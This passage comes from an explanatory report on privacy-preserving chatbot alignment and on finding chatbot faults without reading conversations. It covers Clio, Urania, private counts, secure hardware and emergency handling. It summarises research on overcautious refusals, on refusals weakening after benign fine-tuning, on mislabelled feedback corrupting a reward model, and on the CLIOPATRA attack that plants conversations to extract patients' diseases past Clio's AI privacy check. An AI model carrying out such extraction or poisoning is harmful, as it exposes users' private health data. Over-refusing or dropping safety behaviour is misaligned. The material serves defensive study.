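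Clipping can also harm small groups by reducing their influence on the model. A model that already suits most people makes small errors on their records, which produce short gradients, and large errors on unusual records, which produce long ones. Suppose 900 records each push a parameter up by 0.2, and 100 records each push it down by 2. The parameter moves down, because the downward pushes total 200 and the upward pushes total 180. If the program clips every push to at most 0.5, the downward total falls to 50 and the parameter moves up.

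*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that smaller groups often lose accuracy in private training. Some methods adjust the clipping limit during training, and the paper shows that keeping the limit from falling too low improves results for the groups that do worst. The cause of the unequal losses is still disputed. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), earlier researchers inferred that the losses arise mainly when developers reuse settings from non-private training without retuning them. If so, developers can avoid part of the harm, although tuning uses some of the privacy budget.

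Two of the alignment methods can remove a minority's preferences altogether. AUP-RLHF drops anyone whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half the people in the batch. For example, a batch of 50 people might split into two camps, with gradients that are close within each camp but far apart between them. Before adding noise, the program counts how many people each person is close to, themselves included, and requires an average of at least 40. If 45 people are in one camp and five in the other, the average is 41, so training continues and the program drops all five. If the split is 40 to 10, the average is 34 and training stops.

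Real groups would overlap more than this. An operator could also count two people as close at a larger distance, but would then have to add more noise. The mathematical analysis behind AUP-RLHF assumes everyone's votes follow a single set of preferences, which is a poor assumption for questions that divide the public.

DPPrefSyn accounts for different tastes only in groups above a certain size. With five clusters, Gao and Yang discard any cluster that has fewer than a ninth of the records, because the smallest cluster determines how much of the privacy budget the whole procedure uses. In OpenAssistant, this would remove a distinct group of up to 1,574 records. The remaining clusters affect the synthetic data only in proportion to their size.

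Gao and Yang tested whether the clusters correspond to real differences in taste by having GPT-4 simulate two groups of people, one preferring answers suited to a primary school pupil and the other answers suited to a doctoral student. The method separated the groups well, with 95.6% of one cluster coming from the doctoral group and 93.1% of the other from the pupil group. But the test used no privacy noise and only two deliberately opposite groups, so it is weak evidence that the method would identify a small linguistic or religious minority.

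Research on other kinds of synthetic data gives some reason for concern. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately generally made results more equal. But under strong privacy, separate models were less accurate overall and disadvantaged the minority, because each small group had too little data to outweigh the noise.

Nobody appears to have measured how much alignment quality speakers of minority languages or people with minority views lose when alignment is private. An operator could measure this by setting aside some votes from each group and comparing the reward accuracy of private and non-private models on them. Each group would need enough votes in the test. With 100 pairs from a group, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of five points. With 1,000 pairs, the standard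 error would be 1.5 points.

Small groups are often also the easiest to expose, so dropping the noise could harm them as well as help them. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that membership inference worked best on the smallest groups in every dataset and model it examined. The Romansh speakers might therefore lose the most accuracy from privacy noise and also need its protection most.

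### Larger models and safety behaviour

Most of these experiments used models with two to eight billion parameters, English text and public research data. Results are mixed on whether larger models tolerate noise better. Chen and colleagues suggest that they do, since their eight-billion-parameter model always scored higher than GPT-2, but a bigger and newer model would be expected to score higher anyway. In Gao and Yang's tests on real data, Llama-3-8B was the largest model and lost the most from privacy, 13 points, while Gemma-2-2B lost four. PrivDPO at 32 billion parameters is the best evidence that private alignment can work at a larger scale, although it protects only votes.

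Hardly any of the studies measure safety separately from helpfulness. For Anthropic-HH, Jiang and colleagues had their judge consider helpfulness and harmlessness together. Gao and Yang asked their judge which response was "more helpful and harmless", then told it to explain which one was more helpful. A chatbot that answered ordinary questions better and dangerous ones less carefully could score well on such a test. Zhang and colleagues tested film reviews and summaries, where refusals rarely come up.

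Testing refusals separately matters because further training can weaken them even when the data are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 138 models that researchers had trained further on benign examples, mostly only 1,600 per model. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. None of the reward measures used in the privacy experiments would reliably reveal such a change.

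Nobody seems to have tested whether private training makes this problem better or worse. Clipping might help by keeping the model closer to its original, safer behaviour, while noise might disturb that behaviour at random. Private training also weakens the effect of any small set of records. In the WildReward experiment, 572 wrongly labelled complaints about proper refusals ruined a reward model's scoring of refusals. Differential privacy would probably have reduced that damage, but it would equally reduce the benefit of 572 correct reports about a dangerous answer.

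An operator could measure how privacy noise affects alignment by training two copies of its chatbot on the same feedback, one with noise and one without, and giving both the same harmful requests. It should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since Apertus became far too cautious after ordinary preference training. A medical chatbot could fail by telling someone how to take a fatal dose or by refusing to tell a patient a safe dose.

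## How can operators find failures without reading conversations?

Serious failures are usually too rare for private training to correct, and they barely change averages. Suppose a pension chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month and satisfies 85% of its users. It also gives the wrong deadline to 12 people (including the widow) whose spouses had worked abroad and died shortly before the rules changed. If all 12 would otherwise have been satisfied, the mistake lowers the monthly satisfaction rate by 0.012 percentage points. Chance alone moves that rate by about 0.1 points, so operators can't detect the mistake from the average, even though it could cost 12 people money they are owed.

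The details that developers need to fix the fault could also identify those people. The available methods differ in who sees them.

| Method | Who or what processes citizens' words | What developers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of grouped conversations | A language model on the operator's servers | Descriptions of large groups |
| Private counts | Whoever sorts the reports, or a model | A noisy total for each kind of fault |
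| Secure aggregation | The user's own phone | Totals |
| Protected hardware | A model that staff cannot observe | Totals, usually with noise |
| Review in a secure setting | A few authorised people | Checked descriptions of faults |
| Voluntary reports | Staff whom the user chose to tell | Test questions about invented people |

### Summaries of grouped conversations

Anthropic built the best-known tool for studying conversations that its researchers do not read. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works as follows:

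1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

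Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations about known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find faults by comparing two automatic judgements of the same conversations. Anthropic's safety filters flagged some conversations as harmful, and a model separately rated how worrying each one was. Where the two disagreed across a group of similar conversations, one of them was probably wrong. The comparison showed that the filters often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. The operator of a medical chatbot could use the same method to look for groups of harmless questions that the chatbot refuses.

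The 12 wrong deadlines would probably not show up. If the minimum group size were 50, the program would discard them if they formed their own group, or leave them inside a larger one about survivors' pensions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, however serious.

Errors in the model's judgements are also hard to catch when nobody can check them against the text. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this problem in a project where Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only group descriptions and totals. They first tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

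Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. A correct answer given without hedging may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic had checked how accurately Clio identifies topics, but not how accurately it judges the chatbot's behaviour, and advises against using the group descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

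Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system with 100 artificial medical conversations hidden among real ones from WildChat. Their attacker could plant conversations and knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output. In a further test across four families of models, 163 published descriptions revealed a disease. The AI check meant to catch such leaks flagged none of them and gave more than half of them its top mark for privacy.

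Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know the dates of a study in advance and the planted text would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of conversations. Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups, and they identified nobody. That audit assumed an outsider who works only from published data, so it did not test an attack with planted conversations.

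A public service has fewer conversations, so each one is harder to hide among the rest. When the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when confident, the attack on the Claude version succeeded for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. GOV.UK Chat received about 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks. If a service of that size analysed every conversation, there would be no chance that sampling had left out the one an attacker was looking for.

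### Summaries with a formal guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio, designed by Google researchers, that satisfies differential privacy. The system groups conversations with a differentially private procedure, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent words to the model that writes the group's description. That model never sees a conversation, so nobody can trick it into repeating one.

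Urania's privacy protections make its summaries less detailed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a non-private system also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each privacy budget total here is the sum of the budgets for grouping, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
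| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of these privacy settings to 300 at the strictest. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, the system lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage, which suggests that it dropped some kinds of conversation altogether, though the researchers could not tell which. An AI judge preferred the private summaries in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but it rated both versions poorly, giving each less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

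The guarantee also covers only a single conversation at a time, so someone who complains every week gets less protection. A formal limit still helped against planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues found that the attacker's confident answers were always right against Clio, but right only 15 to 51% of the time against Urania at ε = 25. At ε = 50, they were right 58 to 100% of the time.

A very large service can use much stronger privacy protection. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They reported on roughly 800 groups, which average about 2,500 conversations each. If a single count used the whole privacy budget, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 35,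 which is about 1.4% of an average group but three times the number of people with the wrong deadline. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

### Counting kinds of failure

An operator that wants to know how often particular faults occur can publish a private histogram instead of summaries. This is a count for each category with noise added. How well it works for rare faults depends on whether anyone thought of the category beforehand.

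If a program creates category names from the reports themselves, the names need protection as well as the numbers. For example, if one person complains about survivors' pensions after work in Norway, publishing a category with that name reveals that somebody reported it, whatever number is published with it. *DP-SIPS* (2023) outlines the usual remedy, which is to count the reports in each category, add noise to the counts, and publish only the categories whose noisy count exceeds a threshold.

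If each person submits one report and the noise comes from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, a suitable threshold is:

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

The 1 is the count in the most dangerous case, when a category exists because of a single report. The rest of the formula raises the threshold enough that noise pushes such a category's count above it with probability δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, ln(50,000,000) is about 17.7, so the threshold is about 18.7.

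The wrong deadline has 12 reports, so the program would publish it only if the noise added at least 6.7 to the count. The chance of that is about 0.06%. With 19 reports, it would be 62%, and with 22 it would be 98%.

Loosening δ to 10⁻⁵ would lower the threshold to 11.8, so the category would appear 58% of the time. But if 10,000 categories had a single report each, the chance of publishing at least one of them would rise from 0.01% to about 10%.

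The unit could also wait and analyse two months of reports together. If 12 new people reported the fault each month, the combined reports would contain 24, and the program would almost certainly publish the category. If the unit analysed each month separately, it would probably miss the fault for years. However, another 12 people would receive the wrong deadline while the unit waited.

If staff had put "wrong deadline after foreign work" on a list before collecting any reports, publishing the name would reveal nothing about anyone, so the program would need no threshold. It would publish a noisy count such as 11.2 or 13.5, with a typical error of 1.4. If the list also contained 200 faults that nobody had reported, the largest of their noisy counts would usually be about 5, so a count near 12 would stand out.

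*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) develops this approach for written complaints. A model spreads each record over at most three concepts from a fixed list, with a total weight of no more than 1, and the program adds noise to each concept's total. A version that protects a whole person combines all of that person's records and limits the result to a fixed maximum, so someone who complains 20 times cannot count for more than that. The list must come from public or separate data, because concept names drawn from the confidential complaints would need their own privacy protection.

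Razeghi's system publishes only the ten largest concepts, so it is poorly suited to finding rare faults. When Razeghi planted small numbers of records about a listed concept, that concept seldom reached the published plan. In the versions that add noise to every total, publishing the whole list would not weaken privacy any further, so a feedback unit should publish it.

Razeghi also tested simpler methods on 2,000 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, at ε = 1. One method based its summaries on noisy counts of the regulator's own complaint categories, and an AI judge rated them at least as highly as the new system's summaries. The judge saw only three summaries per method and compared each with the released figures, not the complaints, so the test can't show which method missed more. Still, the result suggests that a service with a good list of categories may not need a more elaborate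 method.

Sorting errors can distort the count more than privacy noise does. If a model sorts all 100,000 conversations and wrongly puts 0.1% of them in the deadline category, it adds 100 false cases to the 12 real ones. If it sorts only 2,000 complaints with the same error rate, it adds two. Asking users to choose the category would avoid the model's mistakes, though some users would choose wrongly.

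Any list of fault categories will be incomplete. The unit could add a "something else" category, but if that category normally receives 300 reports a month, ordinary variation of about 17 would hide 12 extra reports about a new fault. Private counts are therefore good for tracking known faults but not for discovering new ones.

### Keeping the data from staff

Counting normally requires someone to hold the true reports, but several techniques reduce how much the operator can see. The simplest leaves the text on the user's device, which does the analysis and sends back a short answer. Google introduced this method as federated analytics in 2020. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains that only combined results reach Google's engineers.

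Secure aggregation can hide even the short answers. Suppose the widow's phone holds a 1, meaning "wrong deadline", and another user's phone holds a 0. The phones share a secret random number, say 57. The widow's phone adds it to her answer and sends 58, while the other phone subtracts it and sends −57. The server can't work out either person's answer from these numbers, but it can add them to get the correct total, 1. Real systems do this with many phones at once.

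The server still receives the exact total, which can expose someone. An operator could put the widow in a group with 99 fake phones whose answers it had chosen, then subtract those answers from the total. It could also compare totals from before and after her report. Secure aggregation needs added noise to prevent both attacks.

Phones are also too weak to run the best models. A server can run them in protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, which hides the data from the server's operator. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, also running in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The processor encrypts their memory and certifies which code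 is running, and a public log lets outsiders check that code. Google's analysts receive only the final noisy totals.

Google uses the system in Recorder, a transcription app, for users who have turned on data sharing. A small language model inside the hardware sorts their transcripts by topic. According to Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, developers can also use the model to detect whether a user is frustrated, or to grade the app's summaries against the recordings. A pension service could use the same design to compare answers with the regulations and count the mistakes.

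The hardware adds noise once, to the total, so the counts are more accurate than if each phone randomised its own answer. With 100,000 users and ε = 1, the typical error would be 1.4 reports instead of about 300.

Unforeseen categories still have to meet the threshold. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference show how Google's system discovers new labels, with "business meeting" as an example of a common label and "alien encounter" as one the system might have to withhold. It might also have to withhold a label for an unusual pension fault.

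The protection has other gaps. Cheu and colleagues assume the chip maker does not cooperate with the operator, and say the system does not yet prevent leaks through the length of encrypted files, the timing of programs or patterns of memory use. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee in Recorder as ε = 1 for each user, but in the technical paper it applies to each upload. These guarantees are equivalent only if each person contributes one upload to a result.

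None of these techniques stops a trained model from leaking its training data. Suppose developers used protected hardware to train the pension chatbot on citizens' complaints with direct preference optimization. No employee would see the widow's message, but the model would learn as much from it as on an ordinary server and could later repeat it. Secure aggregation has the same weakness when phones send updates to a model, because it hides each phone's update but not the combined result. Addressing this risk requires a training method, such as DP-SGD, that limits how much the model can learn from any one person.

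### Reading in a secure setting

Someone reading the 12 complaints could spot the common cause in minutes. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers work with confidential records under the Five Safes, a set of rules that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. The rules cover the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs.

For the pension chatbot, a safe project would look for wrong answers, not fraud. Safe people would be trained reviewers who face penalties for disclosure. They would work in a safe setting, such as a locked room or a remote desktop that blocks copying. Safe data would have no names or account codes, although the widow's story might still be recognisable. A second person would keep outputs safe by checking every note before it left the setting.

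When Clio finds a suspicious group of conversations, a few authorised employees at Anthropic may read the flagged ones in a secure environment. Tamkin and colleagues say this work can be repetitive and distressing, which is one reason they built Clio to reduce it.

What reviewers read matters more than how much they read. If they read 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations at random, they have an 11% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 wrong deadlines. If all 12 people affected complained, reviewers would find every case by reading the month's 2,000 complaints. At two minutes each, that would take one person 67 hours, or less than two weeks of work.

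A reviewer can also report a fault that affected only one person, which a differentially private program can almost never do. "The chatbot ignores foreign work when it calculates the deadline" describes the chatbot, and anyone could have discovered it by asking the right question. The sentence reveals at most that somebody probably asked. The output checker has to judge whether even that reveals too much, as it might if only one family in a small town could have asked, and the checker may be wrong. This method exposes the widow's words to a few people and relies on their discretion, but it finds faults that the other methods miss.

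### Reports and reproductions

A voluntary report gives staff a better starting point than a log, because the user has already noticed that something is wrong. On the form, the user could pick a fault from a list, identify the rule the answer got wrong, and attach all, part or none of the conversation, with consent as a separate choice. The widow could write that the deadline was wrong for someone whose husband had worked abroad, without adding where he worked or when he died.

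Staff can then reproduce the fault with invented people:

1. They work out which facts seem to cause it, such as foreign work and a death just before the rule change.
2. They write new questions from the regulations, keeping those facts and changing everything else.
3. They put the questions to the chatbot several times and compare the answers with the rule.
4. If the fault appears, they keep the invented questions as a permanent test and delete the report when the case no longer needs it.

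Staff need to repeat each question because a chatbot may answer it differently each time. If it gives the wrong deadline in 30% of attempts, ten attempts have a 97% chance of revealing the fault. If it does so in only 5%, ten attempts have a 40% chance, and staff would need 59 attempts to raise that to 95%.

Writing a new question is safer than editing the widow's, because the facts left after redaction are often enough to identify someone. For example, a question about a plumber's widower who spent four years in Portugal can pose the same legal problem without using any details of her life. If the fault occurs only with Norway's pension treaty, staff must keep Norway but can still change the dates, ages and family details. They should also mix these tests with others they invented from scratch, so that someone reading the collection can't assume each question is based on a real citizen.

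Developers can use these invented cases for training as well as testing. If a model memorises one and repeats it, it does not repeat anything a citizen wrote. Apertus's developers took a similar approach to testing when they turned users' reports of garbled text into an automatic check.

People who don't realise that an answer was wrong won't report it. Someone who trusts a false deadline may find out only when the pension office rejects their claim. The office could ask staff who handle appeals to record when an applicant blames the chatbot. It could then pass on the fault without sharing the applicant's file.

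### When someone is in danger

Staff who read conversations to find faults will sometimes come across a person in danger. A user may write that they have taken an overdose, or threaten to kill a named relative. The reader may feel bound to call for help, but if the unit has promised never to identify anyone, doing so would break that promise.

The law varies with the kind of record. The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life, and American health privacy rules let hospitals disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. CIPSEA has no exception for emergencies.

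The case for an exception is that a life matters more than the confidentiality of one message, and many users would want the operator to act. The service would also lose public trust if its operator read a warning and ignored it.

The first argument against sending the police whenever a detector flags a conversation is the number of false alarms. Suppose ten of the 100,000 monthly conversations involve immediate danger, and the detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be in danger. The police visits would frighten many people who had asked about a relative's illness or a novel's plot. Some people at risk would stop confiding in the chatbot.

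An exception also requires the operator to keep a way to identify who wrote each message. Courts could demand access to it, and a later government could use it for fraud or immigration cases, much as wartime legislation opened the US census. An operator can also easily change the rules for one tool. For example, when Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

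There is a strong case for handling emergencies in the live service, because a feedback unit that receives records in monthly batches would usually read a threat too late. The chatbot can immediately show an emergency number and offer to connect the user to a person, without identifying anyone. If that isn't enough, a trained member of staff could read the message without seeing the user's name, and a second could approve tracing the account only when a life appeared to be in immediate danger. This would require staff on duty at night, and the service would have to tell users about the exception before they typed anything.

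The feedback unit could then promise never to trace a conversation, because it would hold no names, account codes or other means of doing so. Its reviewers would occasionally read something terrible and be unable to help. To reduce that risk, the live service could check for emergencies before passing on any conversation. The report form could also tell users that nobody will respond to their report and show them where to get urgent help.
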